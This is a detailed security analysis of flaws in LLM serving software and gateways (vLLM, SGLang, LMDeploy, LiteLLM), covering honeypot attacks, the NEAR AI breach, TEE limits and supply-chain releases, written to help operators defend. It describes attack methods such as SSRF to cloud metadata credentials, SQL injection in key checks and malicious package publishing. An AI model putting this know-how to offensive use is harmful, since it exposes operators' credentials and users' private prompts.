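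| vLLM, V0 engine | CVE-2025-30165 | engine retired | 0.10.0, by vLLM's advisory |
| TensorRT-LLM | CVE-2025-23254 | keyed check | 0.18.2 |
| TensorRT-LLM | CVE-2025-33255, CVE-2026-24142 | allowlist for weight handles | 1.2 |
| Modular Max | CVE-2025-60455 | msgpack | June 2025 |
| Sarathi-Serve | no CVE | none | unpatched when Oligo reported |
| SGLang | CVE-2026-3059 | update | 0.5.10 |
| SGLang | ten flaws, May to July 2026 | msgpack under way | no announced fix |
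| KTransformers | CVE-2026-63767 | code change | after 0.6.3 |
| LMDeploy | CVE-2026-76850 | JSON with a fixed schema | 0.16.0 |
| LMCache | CVE-2026-105192 | msgpack without pickle | 0.5.6 |
| llama.cpp | CVE-2026-137567 | bounds check | b12658 |

### How common these flaws are

*LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* gives a rough measure of how common unsafe deserialization is, the category that includes pickle flaws. It covers 295 GitHub advisories from January 2025 to January 2026, found by searching for words such as "llm", "openai" and "vllm". Of these, 22 (about 7.5%) were cases of unsafe deserialization. Because a keyword can match software unrelated to language models, the researchers also sorted the 133 affected packages by hand and found that 35 of the advisories concerned unrelated software. In a random sample of 100 from the remaining 260, deserialization came up nine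 times.

Unsafe deserialization is therefore common but accounts for well under a tenth of the flaws reported in this software. That figure includes pickles in files as well as in network messages, so the share of ShadowMQ-style flaws can be no higher. But the count depends on how each advisory labels its flaw, and labels vary. The LMCache flaw is too recent for the study, but OffSeq's record of it lists only missing authentication as the weakness, so a count of deserialization flaws based on that record would miss one of the clearest examples.

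### The private-network defence

Maintainers can reasonably reply to much of this that they never meant these channels to accept untrusted connections. vLLM's maintainers told users of the old engine to keep it on a secure network. llama.cpp's documentation calls its RPC server "fragile and insecure" and warns against running it on an open network. NVIDIA's description in GCVE (2025) of the first TensorRT-LLM flaw assumes that the attacker already has local access to the server.

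For vLLM's V0 engine, the defence mostly holds. The secondary machines themselves open the connection to the primary and unpickle what it sends, so an attacker has to take over the primary or redirect traffic on the local network. OSV's score of 8.0 is likewise based on an attacker who is on the same or a neighbouring network and already has some access. If the heating company runs its model on one machine, it never opens this channel.

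The defence depends on default settings, however, because many operators never change them. A program that listens on localhost accepts connections only from the same machine. One that listens on all interfaces, often written 0.0.0.0, accepts them from every network the machine is attached to, and only a firewall or the network's layout keeps strangers out. By this test several projects did badly:

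- SGLang's media-generation code opened one socket on all interfaces whatever address the operator had configured, as Antiproof found. A second socket, in the May note, used 0.0.0.0 by default.
- vLLM's optional link to Mooncake, a system that moves KV caches between machines, also listened on all interfaces. Corgea's *vLLM Allows Remote Code Execution via Mooncake Integration* points out that operators could not restrict it to a private network. vLLM fixed that flaw in 0.8.0, and then had to fix another of the same kind in 0.8.5, which scores 10.0 in INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32444* (2025).
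- KTransformers opened its scheduler's socket on all interfaces.

LMCache had a safer default, since its cache server listened only on localhost. But a cache shared by several machines can't use that setting, and in the project's example for Kubernetes, a system for running containers across many machines, the server listened on every interface. Operators who copied the example got this unsafe setting until the developers changed it in version 0.5.6.

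Operators are hardly to blame for ignoring advice about private networks when the software opened the channel to every network on its own. With SGLang, an operator could follow the advice, set a private address, and still have an open socket.

LMDeploy had a different problem. According to HOL's *CVE-2026-76850*, a web route that required no key by default let a caller choose which machine the server connected to for its internal messages. The server would then fetch the dangerous message itself, so a firewall that blocks only incoming connections to the internal port would not prevent the attack.

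A private network may also include untrusted users or compromised software. Corgea mentions GPU clusters where different customers submit jobs, and Kubernetes installations where one compromised container can reach the control ports of others. Severity scores differ so widely partly because scorers weigh this risk differently. For the two TensorRT-LLM flaws of May 2026, NVIDIA assumed an attacker with local access and gave scores of 7.5 and 6.3, while NVD assumed network access and gave both 9.8. NVIDIA's scores suit a machine used by only one team, and NVD's are closer for a shared cluster.

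Oligo also searched the public internet for sockets that used ZeroMQ without encryption and found thousands. It identified them by the greeting ZeroMQ sends at the start of a connection, which is the same for every program that uses the library, so most of them may have nothing to do with AI. Oligo says some clearly belonged to inference servers in production, but it doesn't count the vulnerable model servers. Operators can learn more by listing the open sockets on their own machines while the server is running. Checking the configuration file is not enough, because SGLang opened a socket that did not follow it.

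## Attacks on running servers: LMDeploy and NEAR AI

Researchers found most of the flaws described so far and reported what an attacker could do with them, but two cases from 2026 involved real attackers. In April, someone attacked a decoy running the model server LMDeploy less than 13 hours after an advisory for it appeared in GitHub's main index. In November, an intruder used a flaw in SGLang to break into NEAR AI, a company that sells private AI inference, and may have seen customers' confidential requests.

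### An image loader that fetched any address

LMDeploy, from Shanghai AI Laboratory, can serve models that accept images. Like vLLM, it lets a caller send a link instead of the image. Before version 0.12.3, its image loader downloaded from any web address in the request, according to GCVE's *GHSA-6W67-HWM5-92MQ* (2026), a copy of the advisory. The loader didn't check whether the address belonged to a public website or to a machine on the operator's network.

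This exposed the server to server-side request forgery, in which an outsider makes a server fetch an address the outsider chooses. A firewall may block outsiders from a company's database but let the model server reach it, because the server is already inside the network. Some services require no password because they accept connections only from their own machine. Any such service on the model server's machine will accept the image loader's requests, since they come from the same machine.

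The most valuable target is usually the cloud metadata service. Cloud providers give each rented machine an internal address where its programs can look up facts about the machine, including temporary credentials for storage and other services, so operators don't have to keep keys in files. The older version of Amazon's metadata service answers any simple request from the machine without checking whether the program has a legitimate need, so it also answers requests from the image loader.

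By default, LMDeploy listened on all network interfaces and required no API key, which made the flaw easier to reach. Igor Stepansky of Orca Security found the flaw and tested it on the code as of February 4, 2026.

In the advisory's attack scenario, the attacker receives the credentials, but the published test proves only that the loader will fetch an address on the local machine. An image decoder would normally reject credentials because they are text, so what the attacker learns depends on what the server sends back. At the least, the server's errors could reveal whether a database was listening on a given port, according to Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026).

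### Twelve and a half hours

Sysdig, a cloud security company, runs a fleet of honeypots, decoy servers that exist only to record attacks. It added one with a vulnerable LMDeploy shortly after the advisory appeared in GitHub's main index. Its timeline, in UTC, is as follows:

```
April 18, 15:09   advisory appears in LMDeploy's own repository
April 20, 21:16   flaw enters the US National Vulnerability Database
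April 21, 15:04   advisory appears in GitHub's main index
April 22, 03:35   first attack on the decoy
```

Sysdig's figure of 12 hours and 31 minutes runs from the third of these times. Sysdig left out the first because people can't easily search for advisories in individual repositories and have to follow each project. This fairly measures how quickly attackers react to the main index, but operators and attackers who followed LMDeploy's repository had about 84 hours' notice. The decoy went up too late to record an attack in the first three days, so the first real attack may have come before April 22.

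At the time of the attack, Sysdig knew of no exploit code on GitHub or in the major public collections. The attacker hardly needed any, because the advisory included a sample request. The attacker's first request named the same model and internal address as the sample. NIST's *CVE-2026-33626 Detail* tags the advisory as an "Exploit".

Sysdig argues that generative AI speeds up such attacks because a detailed advisory can serve as a prompt for writing an exploit. That is plausible, but this case is weak evidence for it, since the attacker could have copied the example by hand. The advisory's details were also useful to operators, who could see which function was at fault and filter requests to it until they had updated.

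The Hacker News (2026) listed the affected versions as 0.12.0 and earlier, but the advisory covers everything before 0.12.3. Anyone running 0.12.1 or 0.12.2 who relied on the article could have wrongly concluded that they were safe.

### What the attacker looked for

The attacker sent ten distinct requests over about eight minutes, starting with an attempt to fetch the cloud credentials. Two minutes later, the attacker tried to reach Redis, a database that often stores cached prompts on inference machines. Next, the attacker made the server contact an outside service that records incoming connections. If the service records a connection, the attacker knows that the server fetches addresses on command, even when its reply reveals nothing.

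The attacker then downloaded the server's description of its own routes and called an administrative route that cuts the link between two machines in disaggregated serving. The route required no authentication by default. The attacker then tried three more local ports in 36 seconds, including the standard MySQL port. Sysdig took that speed as a sign that the attacker was using a script.

Sysdig also concluded from the administrative call that the attacker understood LMDeploy's architecture. That could be right, but the attacker had just downloaded a list of routes and may have picked one from it. The call didn't include the name of a machine to disconnect, so it probably would have done nothing even on a real cluster.

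A decoy server is good evidence of how fast attackers move and what they look for. It has no ordinary users, so nearly all its traffic is suspicious, and it records every request in full. This one showed that at least one person or script was looking for LMDeploy, a fairly obscure program with 7,798 GitHub stars, roughly a tenth as many as vLLM. But it can't show whether anyone broke into a real company's server, or how many tried. The Hacker News described the flaw as under active exploitation, which is true if an attempt on a decoy counts. At the time of Sysdig's post, CISA had not added the flaw to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities.

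Sysdig sells tools that detect attacks while they happen, and its post recommends several of its own detection rules, so the company has a commercial reason to stress that attackers move faster than operators can update. That interest doesn't affect the timestamps, but the broader claim that attackers regularly do this to AI software within hours is based largely on Sysdig's own observations.

### Why 7.5 may be too low

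The LMDeploy flaw has a CVSS score of 7.5 (high). An attacker can exploit it over a network without an account. The score reflects a high impact on confidentiality but none on integrity or availability, because the flaw lets an attacker read data but not change it.

The CVSS Scope metric records whether the harm stays within the flawed component, and the scorer decided that it does. But the credentials belong to a cloud account and the databases are separate programs, so the opposite answer seems at least as defensible. With everything else unchanged, that answer would give a CVSS 3.1 score of 8.6.

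Even the score of 8.6 doesn't account for what an attacker can do with stolen credentials. A GPU server has to load large weight files, so operators commonly give it access to cloud storage. Sysdig says that such servers tend to have broad permissions, which may extend to training data and other cloud accounts, though it gives no figures. If the server's credentials also allow writing, a read-only flaw could let an attacker replace a model or delete a dataset. The same flaw matters much less if the credentials only give access to a single folder of public weights.

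Sysdig goes further and says this kind of access is often a more valuable foothold than many code-execution flaws. That is hard to accept, because an attacker who can run code on a server can make all the same requests and do much more.

### Which controls would have worked

The simplest remedy was to install LMDeploy 0.12.3, which checks an address before fetching it. The fix proposed in the advisory looks up the IP address behind a link and refuses the link if that address is in one of five local or private ranges. Like SGLang's denylist for pickle, this check blocks only what is on its list. It also has to apply to the address the server finally connects to, which can differ from the link's if the website redirects the request.

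Amazon's newer metadata service requires a session token, which a program must obtain with a special kind of request and attach when asking for credentials. LMDeploy's image loader could only send plain download requests, so it could not have obtained a token. Operators can turn off the older service, which Sysdig considers the most worthwhile single control against such flaws. They can also limit how far the metadata service's replies travel, so that the replies don't reach programs in most containers.

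Operators can also restrict the server's outgoing connections to the few places it needs, such as model storage and logging. The server then can't download images from customers' links. This wouldn't affect the heating company, because its application uploads the photograph itself. The company could also strip links from requests before they reach the server.

None of these controls would have stopped the whole session:

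| Attempt | LMDeploy 0.12.3 | Metadata session tokens | Cloud firewall on outgoing traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch cloud credentials | blocks | block | no effect |
| Reach databases on the same machine | blocks | no effect | no effect |
| Contact an outside service | probably allows | no effect | blocks |
| Call the administrative route | no address to check | no effect | no effect |

Traffic within a machine never reaches the firewall, and Amazon's cloud firewall doesn't filter requests to the metadata service. A firewall on the machine itself could filter both. The databases need passwords even if they accept only local connections, and the administrative route needs its own authentication.

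Sysdig also advises operators to watch for connections from the model server to local and private addresses. It says there should be none in normal operation, but a model split across several machines makes such connections constantly, and so does a server that uses a local Redis cache. An alert is useful only if it excludes the connections the operator expects.

Because updating doesn't undo an earlier theft, Sysdig recommends replacing the credentials of any server that was reachable from the internet while it ran 0.12.2 or earlier.

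### How many servers are exposed

An attack like this one needs a server that strangers can reach. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that in September 2026, researchers at Mysterium VPN found 36,769 AI endpoints exposed to the internet. Only 2% of them, or about 735, had an HTTP authentication gate, where the web server requires credentials from callers.

The other 98% may not all be usable by anyone. Many servers show a status page to everyone and require a key only to run the model, so the result depends on which route a scanner tries. The count is better evidence that operators leave these services visible than that they leave them unprotected. Mysterium also benefits from a large number because it sells a VPN service, which is one way to take a server off the public internet.

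The security company Intruder tested exposed servers running Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own computer, by sending the word "Hello" to those that listed a model. A reply is more direct evidence than a missing login page because it proves that a stranger can use the model. Ollama ships without authentication, and LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) counted 12,269 open instances in February.

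Censys, which scans the whole public IPv4 internet, found a much larger number. Hinton (2026), in *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers*, reports that in July 2026 Censys found AI-related software open to the internet on 267,915 servers, up 63% from 164,088 nine months earlier. But 113,926 of the servers found in July ran n8n, a workflow automation tool that often doesn't run a model. Censys sells tools for managing exposure, though its report cautions that an exposed server isn't necessarily vulnerable.

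The largest of these counts is about 22 times the smallest, mainly because they measure different things. None is a count of vulnerable LMDeploy servers. Requiring a login doesn't guarantee much protection either. Wiz found that 294 of 3,074 exposed LiteLLM gateways accepted the example administrator key, according to The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways* (2026).

### The breach at NEAR AI

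NEAR AI runs open models for its customers and promises to keep their requests private even from itself. On November 8, 2026, an attacker exploited a flaw in SGLang to run code on one of NEAR AI's inference servers. The company published its *Security Incident Report* (2026) the next day.

The attacker used that server to get into other parts of the company's infrastructure, including an internal system behind Private Chat, a product NEAR AI had already deprecated. The attacker downloaded the names and email addresses of about 100 users from that system, along with plan and balance information for some of them. The attacker also reached 18 AI agents on an older deployment and took their chat histories, settings and logs. Two customers' API keys were exposed in logs. NEAR AI found no sign that the attacker had opened stored Private Chat conversations or uploaded files.

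All the confirmed thefts of user data therefore came from systems the company had retired or was moving away from. NEAR AI hasn't explained how the attacker got from the inference server to those systems, but the damage would have been smaller without any path between them.

The attacker could have read customers' requests as the server processed them that day, including those sent in confidential mode. NEAR AI doesn't say whether this happened, and it may not be able to tell, because reading a program's memory doesn't necessarily leave a trace.

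NEAR AI revoked all active sessions and administrator credentials, took Private Chat offline and installed a fix for SGLang on all its inference servers. It also reported the flaw to the SGLang project. The Hacker News' *SGLang RCE Exploit Breaches NEAR AI, Steals Data From 18 Agents* (2026) reports that, as of November 10, NEAR AI had not given a CVE or the affected versions, or said whether SGLang had released a fix. No further details appear to have come out by early December.

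No published evidence shows that NEAR AI had neglected an update, or links the breach to any of the many SGLang flaws made public in 2026, including the code-evaluation flaw that OffSeq had listed three weeks earlier. The company's report to the project suggests that the flaw used in the breach may have been new to SGLang's maintainers, but this is unconfirmed. If it was new, no scanner could have flagged it and there was no update to install.

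Because of this silence, other operators of SGLang can't tell whether their servers have the same flaw. The LMDeploy attack illustrates the case for withholding details until a fix is available to everyone. But disclosing the affected versions, or a setting that avoids the flaw, would have helped operators without showing attackers how to exploit it.

People who never dealt with NEAR AI directly may have been affected too. In October, the browser maker Brave said its Leo assistant ran some chats on a model that NEAR AI hosts. The company hasn't disclosed whether any of those chats went through the compromised server. It told users who hadn't heard from it that they didn't need to do anything, but didn't say whether it had contacted the people whose requests passed through the server that day.

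### What the protected hardware could prove

Confidential mode runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-protected area meant to keep data private even from the machine's operator. The processor encrypts the area's memory and blocks all other software on the machine, including the host's operating system, from accessing it. An administrator at NEAR AI or its hosting company who tried to read that memory should see only encrypted data.

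A customer can't check this by looking at a website, so the hardware supplies evidence, known as attestation. In a typical design, the hardware computes a hash *h* of the software it loads into the environment. The environment also creates a pair of keys, keeps the private one to itself and hands out the public one, *p*. The customer sends a fresh random number *n* and receives a signed statement:

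*s* = Sign(*h*, *n*, *p*)

The signature is made with a key that the chip's manufacturer has certified. The customer verifies the signature, compares *h* with the hash of the software they expect, and encrypts the request with *p*. The random number prevents anyone from passing off an old statement as a new one.

A valid statement proves that a genuine chip loaded exactly this software and that the private key needed to read the request is inside the environment, but not that the software is free of flaws. If the expected software includes a vulnerable version of SGLang, a server running that version still produces a valid statement.

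Encryption didn't help either, because the environment has to decrypt a request before a model in an ordinary inference server can work on it. SGLang ran inside the environment, so once the attacker could run code there, that code could read whatever SGLang could. The hash in such a design describes the software at startup, so a customer who requested a new attestation during the attack would probably have received a valid one.

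NEAR AI acknowledges that confidential computing offers no protection against "a vulnerability in the software running inside the environment". It now intends to analyse the inference software as rigorously as the protected hardware. It also publishes the code, dependencies and configuration of its confidential service, so outsiders can work out what *h* should be and search the components for known flaws, though this would not reveal unknown ones.

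The TEE still guards against the threats it was designed for, such as a curious employee or a dishonest hosting company. But it can't protect requests from the program that reads them. That program includes the web framework, the image decoder and everything else that handles untrusted input, so a flaw in any of them could have the same result. Operators can reduce the risk by putting less software inside the environment, for example by leaving out unused video support.

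### Bait in real requests

NEAR AI could say only that the attacker might have seen requests. A study published eleven days after the breach used a method that can show whether someone has read a prompt. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes how the security company Dragos planted unique links and credentials in about two million prompts and waited for someone to use them. Each link or credential appeared in only one prompt, so any use of it meant somebody had read that prompt.

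The study, which ran from July to November 2026, found breaches at three inference providers. The earliest dated from mid-July, and none of the three companies had noticed, according to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026). In the largest breach, the attacker took every planted request sent during a few short periods in late October and sometimes tried the stolen cloud keys within hours. Real customers' requests travelled alongside the planted ones, and Dragos considers it almost certain that the attackers copied them too. Some of the stolen prompts had a setting meant to stop the provider from storing them.

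This is stronger evidence of harm than Sysdig's decoy, because the attackers were inside working companies. It is less useful for establishing the cause, because the break-ins may have had nothing to do with a flaw in a model server. Dragos, like Sysdig, sells security monitoring.

In that largest breach, the stolen requests included some that the provider had rejected before any model ran, so the attacker was probably copying traffic where it entered the provider's systems. A TEE could have protected those requests if they had stayed encrypted until they were inside it. At NEAR AI, the attacker was already inside the TEE.

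## LiteLLM: when to pin a library and when to update it

LiteLLM is a gateway that gives applications one interface to more than 100 model APIs. It can run as a Python library inside an application or as a proxy server that a company shares. The proxy stores the company's keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and other providers in a database and gives each team a virtual key that works only at the proxy. An attacker who takes over the proxy gets all the providers' keys, which may be more than they would find in a model server.

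In 2026, attackers exploited flaws in old versions of LiteLLM and twice published malicious new versions. Operators who always updated immediately risked installing a malicious release, while those who never updated kept running versions with the flaws.

### Where each flaw lies

In August, Microsoft (2026) described a break-in at a LiteLLM gateway. The attackers took the provider keys, the gateway's master key and its database login details from the running process. They used these credentials to copy the stored model settings and virtual keys. They also removed rival cryptocurrency miners, installed their own, and added an SSH key so they could return.

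Microsoft is confident that the attackers came in through the exposed gateway. The evidence fits a combination of two flaws, but Microsoft does not claim to have proved this.

CVE-2026-42271 is a flaw in LiteLLM's routes for testing connections to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which would start any program the caller named. The routes required a valid key but didn't check whether its holder was an administrator, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)*. CVE-2026-48710 is the Host header flaw in Starlette, which LiteLLM depends on. Researchers at Horizon3.ai found that it let an attacker bypass the key check, so someone without a key could use the two flaws together to run code. CybelAngel's *Top 7 Things to Know About the LiteLLM CVE-2026-42271 Exploit* rates the combination 10.0, compared with a medium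 score for the Starlette flaw alone.

Indusface's *CVE-2026-42271* calls for updating both LiteLLM and Starlette. Every key holder can still run programs through the test routes if operators update only Starlette, and the Starlette flaw may still undermine other checks if they update only LiteLLM.

On October 13, the security company Check Point described two more flaws, both in LiteLLM's own code. Palmer reports that anyone with an account could exploit them. CVE-2026-35029 was a missing permission check that let ordinary users change the gateway's configuration and use it to run their own Python code. CVE-2026-59823 was a server-side request forgery flaw that could expose provider keys by redirecting the gateway's outgoing requests.

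At least one of these, CVE-2026-35029, was already public, since Cybersecurity Help's *SB2026040799* (2026) had listed it on April 7, six months earlier. The table also includes two other sets of flaws that matter for the choice between pinning and updating.

| Flaw | Located in | What an attacker needs | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-42271 | LiteLLM | any valid key | LiteLLM 1.83.7 |
| CVE-2026-48710 | Starlette | network access | Starlette 1.0.1 |
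| CVE-2026-35029 | LiteLLM | an account | LiteLLM 1.83.0 |
| CVE-2026-59823 | LiteLLM | an account | LiteLLM 1.83.9 or earlier |
| CVE-2026-42208 | LiteLLM | network access | LiteLLM 1.83.7 |
| Obsidian Security's chain of three flaws | LiteLLM | an account | LiteLLM 1.83.14 |

### Two malicious versions in March

On March 24, 2026, attackers published LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 on PyPI, Python's public package index. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) confirms that both contained code to collect cloud keys, SSH keys and database passwords and send them to a domain that resembled LiteLLM's own. In 1.82.7, the code ran only when a program loaded the gateway. Willison (2026) points out in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8* that installing 1.82.8 was enough, because it added a file that Python processes every time it starts.

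LiteLLM says the versions were available for about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes. PyPI's figure is more reliable because PyPI quarantined the package and breaks the time down into 79 minutes until the first report and another 72 until the quarantine. An operator who searched the logs for only the first 40 minutes could miss an infected machine. LiteLLM is more cautious in its instructions than in its estimate, and tells users to check every installation up to 16:00.

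PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the two versions. LiteLLM normally has about 1,700 installations a minute, so the share that took the newest version was roughly:

119,000 / (1,700 × 152) ≈ 46%

PyPI concludes that 40 to 50% of installations were unpinned. The number of infected machines is harder to estimate, because a build system may download the same package many times a day. In August, *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported that the releases may also have exposed credentials from hundreds of thousands of build pipelines. Corgea (2026) warns against reading too much into those figures.

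Pinning LiteLLM to version 1.82.6 or earlier kept out both malicious releases. Users of LiteLLM's official Docker image were also safe, because its developers pin the packages inside it. But some teams that had never chosen LiteLLM could still install a malicious release through an agent framework that depended on LiteLLM without pinning it.

A missing pin had also let the attackers into LiteLLM. Its build system ran an unpinned copy of Trivy, a security scanner, in an environment that held the passwords for publishing releases. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026) say they believe a compromised version of Trivy stole those passwords.

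### A signed malicious release in October

LiteLLM rebuilt its release process after March. It moved testing and publishing into separate repositories, stopped using long-lived passwords to publish on PyPI, and began signing its Docker images. On October 21, the new process built, signed and published a malicious version, 1.107.0.

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a master key that LiteLLM accidentally published in a public repository in May. Staff noticed the mistake but never revoked the key. In October, an attacker used it to enter an internal tool and found a GitHub token there with organization-owner rights. The attacker then stole two engineers' tokens and made the release process build from a malicious repository.

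A release normally needed approval from an account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. That week, LiteLLM had relaxed the rule to publish bug fixes more often. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another. The stricter rule might not have stopped the attack, since anyone with an owner's token could remove it.

Version 1.107.0 was on PyPI from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC, and Wiz put its downloads at about 49,000, according to PyTorchKR's *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026). This time, anyone who ran the official Docker image under the tags "latest", "main-latest" or "main-stable" during the attack also got a malicious version. The publisher moves these tags to newer releases, so even "main-stable" doesn't pin the image. To do that, an operator has to specify the image's digest, a hash of its contents.

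Checking the signature would not have helped, because it was genuine and correctly showed that LiteLLM's release process had produced the package.

### What a lock file keeps out and keeps in

A lock file pins every package in an installation, including transitive dependencies such as Starlette, to an exact version and a hash. Tools such as uv and pip-compile can generate one. PyPI warns that the output of `pip freeze`, which lists installed packages, isn't a lock file because it has no hashes.

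Pinning an exact version would have protected a team from both attacks even without a hash, because the attackers used new version numbers. A hash can't protect a team that regenerates its lock file during an attack, because the tool will record the malicious file's hash as the correct one.

A lock file also preserves every flaw in the versions it lists. After the March attack, LiteLLM audited 20 of its earlier PyPI releases, published their hashes and marked them all "clean", meaning that each matched its source code and contained none of the attackers' code. It advised users to pin 1.82.6 or earlier until it had a verified new release. But according to the version ranges published later, all 20 had the MCP flaw that let key holders run programs. Eight of them, including 1.82.6, also had CVE-2026-42208, which attackers could exploit without a key.

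That flaw, an SQL injection, was in the code that checks callers' keys. The proxy inserted each caller's key directly into the text of a database query, so a stranger could send text that the database would treat as part of the command. Dholakia and Jaffer, in *Security Update*, list versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6 as affected. The range includes 1.83.0, the verified release that LiteLLM published on March 30 to end the crisis.

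Attackers exploited the flaw within 36 hours of its disclosure in late April, according to The Hacker News' *LiteLLM CVE-2026-42208 SQL Injection Exploited within 36 Hours of Disclosure* (2026). About a month earlier, Dholakia and Jaff had written that their investigation so far indicated nobody could attack the proxy without logging in. Their search for signs of one attack was reasonable, but users could easily have taken the result to mean that the proxy was secure in general.

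### How long to wait

Package installers can refuse any release younger than a set age, a rule called a dependency cooldown. PyPI uses three days in its examples. Its report also covers Telnyx, another package that attackers compromised in March through the Trivy theft. PyPI quarantined the malicious Telnyx release after 3 hours and 42 minutes. A one-day cooldown would have been enough to avoid this attack and the two LiteLLM attacks.

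Three cases is a small sample, and people noticed all three quickly. Malicious code that stayed inactive for its first two weeks could outlast a one-week cooldown. Cooldowns also depend on someone examining a release before others install it. In March, PyPI received 13 reports from worried users, and if all users had been waiting, some of those reports would have come later. Security companies would still catch some attacks by scanning new packages, and researchers at one of them, Upwind, were the first to report the October release.

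A week is far too long to wait for an urgent fix. Attackers took at most 36 hours to target CVE-2026-42208 and less than 13 to target the LMDeploy decoy. PyPI therefore recommends combining a cooldown with vulnerability scanning. Dependabot and Renovate, which propose updates automatically, skip the cooldown for security fixes by default.

### The same year under three policies

Suppose the heating company has put a LiteLLM proxy on the internet, and it is running version 1.82.6 on the morning of March 24. It could follow one of three policies:

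- **Always latest:** it installs the newest version once a day.
- **Fixed pin:** it keeps 1.82.6, with its hash, and changes nothing.
- **Pin with a fast lane:** it uses a lock file and takes ordinary releases once they are a week old, but installs fixes for serious published flaws the same day.

| Event in 2026 | Always latest | Fixed pin | Pin with a fast lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 24: malicious 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | at risk for 2.5 hours | safe | safe |
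| April 7: CVE-2026-35029 listed | already fixed | exposed | already fixed |
| Late April: CVE-2026-42208 disclosed, then attacked | already fixed | exposed | fixed within a day |
| June 8: CISA lists CVE-2026-42271 as exploited | already fixed | exposed | already fixed |
| June 15: Obsidian's chain disclosed | already fixed | probably exposed | fixed within a day |
| October 21: malicious 1.107.0 | at risk for 1.7 hours | safe | safe |

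The June 8 date comes from the security company Brandefense.

**Always latest** does well against flaws because LiteLLM tends to release a fix before it publishes the advisory. Its weakness is the two attacks. If the daily installation happens at a random time, the chance of hitting each one is the length of the attack divided by the 1,440 minutes in a day:

```
March:         152 / 1,440 = 10.6%
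October:       103 / 1,440 =  7.2%
at least one:  1 − (0.894 × 0.928) = 17%
```

A build system that fetches the newest version every hour would have installed both. A flaw harms the company only if an attacker finds the server and exploits it, whereas a malicious release starts collecting keys on its own, even behind a firewall. Always installing the latest LiteLLM also doesn't necessarily update its dependencies. When pip updates LiteLLM in place, it normally keeps the installed version of Starlette if that version still meets LiteLLM's requirements.

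**The fixed pin** avoids both attacks completely, and it's easy to justify for a few days while the developers investigate. But by early December, the company would have spent more than seven months on a version with a flaw that outsiders were known to exploit. Taking the proxy off the public internet would reduce the danger, but it would not stop an employee with an account or an attacker who had taken over one of the company's applications. The longer the company keeps the pin, the harder it is to update, because an urgent fix then comes with months of other changes that may break something.

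**The fast lane** has the best record here, but it takes the most work. Someone has to keep reading advisories, deciding which are serious and testing fixes at short notice, because one fix can leave other flaws open. According to Daily Security Review's *Obsidian Finds CVSS 9.9 Attack Chain in LiteLLM AI Gateway*, operators who updated to 1.83.7 to fix the MCP flaw but stopped before 1.83.14 were still exposed to Obsidian's chain, which let an ordinary user become an administrator and run code.

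The more serious objection is that the fast lane skips the wait that keeps malicious releases out. An attacker who presents a malicious version as a security fix could get it installed the same day. The attacker who controlled LiteLLM's GitHub organization in October might have been able to publish a convincing advisory.

To reduce this risk, the company can install the oldest version that contains the fix, which other people have had the most time to examine. For CVE-2026-42208 that was 1.83.7, although LiteLLM recommended 1.83.10. The company can also compare the package with the source code on GitHub. In both attacks, the malicious code wasn't in the project's official source, so the comparison would have shown the difference. Comparing takes more effort when a package includes compiled files, which don't match the source line by line.

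The fast lane is worth the work for an exposed gateway. The ordinary wait could also be shorter than a week. Two or three days would have been more than enough in these attacks, and a shorter wait would bring in fixes released without an advisory sooner.

### What no version policy covers

Some risks have little to do with the version. For instance, Wiz found the example administrator key on some public gateways, and an operator has to change it by hand because no update removes it. Microsoft recommends keeping provider keys in a separate secret store and allowing outgoing connections only to known addresses. The connection limit should have blocked the malicious releases from sending keys to their lookalike domains.

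After a malicious release, the operator has to clean the machine before replacing its keys. The October release ran whenever Python started, including when someone ran pip, so users had to delete the malicious files before using pip to install 1.106.2, as PyTorchKR explains. New keys entered before the machine is clean could also be stolen. In another break-in that Microsoft investigated, at a document search system called RAGFlow, the attackers had altered the software to copy each provider key as someone entered it.

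A fast lane also needs a public fix. When LiteLLM told users to pin 1.106.2 in October, it was already giving enterprise customers a release that fixed an undisclosed flaw, with publication due on October 27. Users of the public version may have been pinning a vulnerable release, with no advisory to check it against. LiteLLM now plans to handle its most severe flaws this way, sending fixes to a private registry before it publishes the patch and advisory. Organizations with access will have time to update before attackers can read about the flaw. But any attacker who obtains the private release could compare it with the public one and find the flaw while other users wait for the fix.

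## vLLM's remote-code setting: when loading a model runs code

The malicious LiteLLM releases ran code when someone installed or started the package. Loading a model can also run code, because some model repositories include Python files. vLLM is meant to run those files only if the operator turns on a setting called trust_remote_code, which is off by default. Four flaws disclosed between December 2025 and June 2026 could let a model run code on a vLLM server even with the setting off.

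### Why a model comes with code

Most models don't need their own code. A file called config.json gives the model's type and dimensions, and the loading library already has code for that type. The usual library is Transformers, from Hugging Face, which also runs the largest site for sharing models. But when researchers invent something new, such as a way to represent the order of words, no library supports it yet. They have to publish the code with the weights, or every user would have to write it again.

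*An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) found that 36,697 of 2,107,935 Hugging Face repositories, or 1.74%, contained code that runs when a model is loaded. The number of these repositories added each month grew from dozens in late 2022 to 4,898 in April 2025. About 64% were for generating text, and 13% were for feature extraction, a category that includes embedding models.

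The auto_map entry in config.json specifies which Python class the library should use. The library downloads and imports the file that contains the class, which runs the file's code with all the permissions of the process that loads it. With trust_remote_code off, the library should use only its own code and refuse any model that needs code from elsewhere. An operator who leaves it off therefore expects to get only data from the repository.

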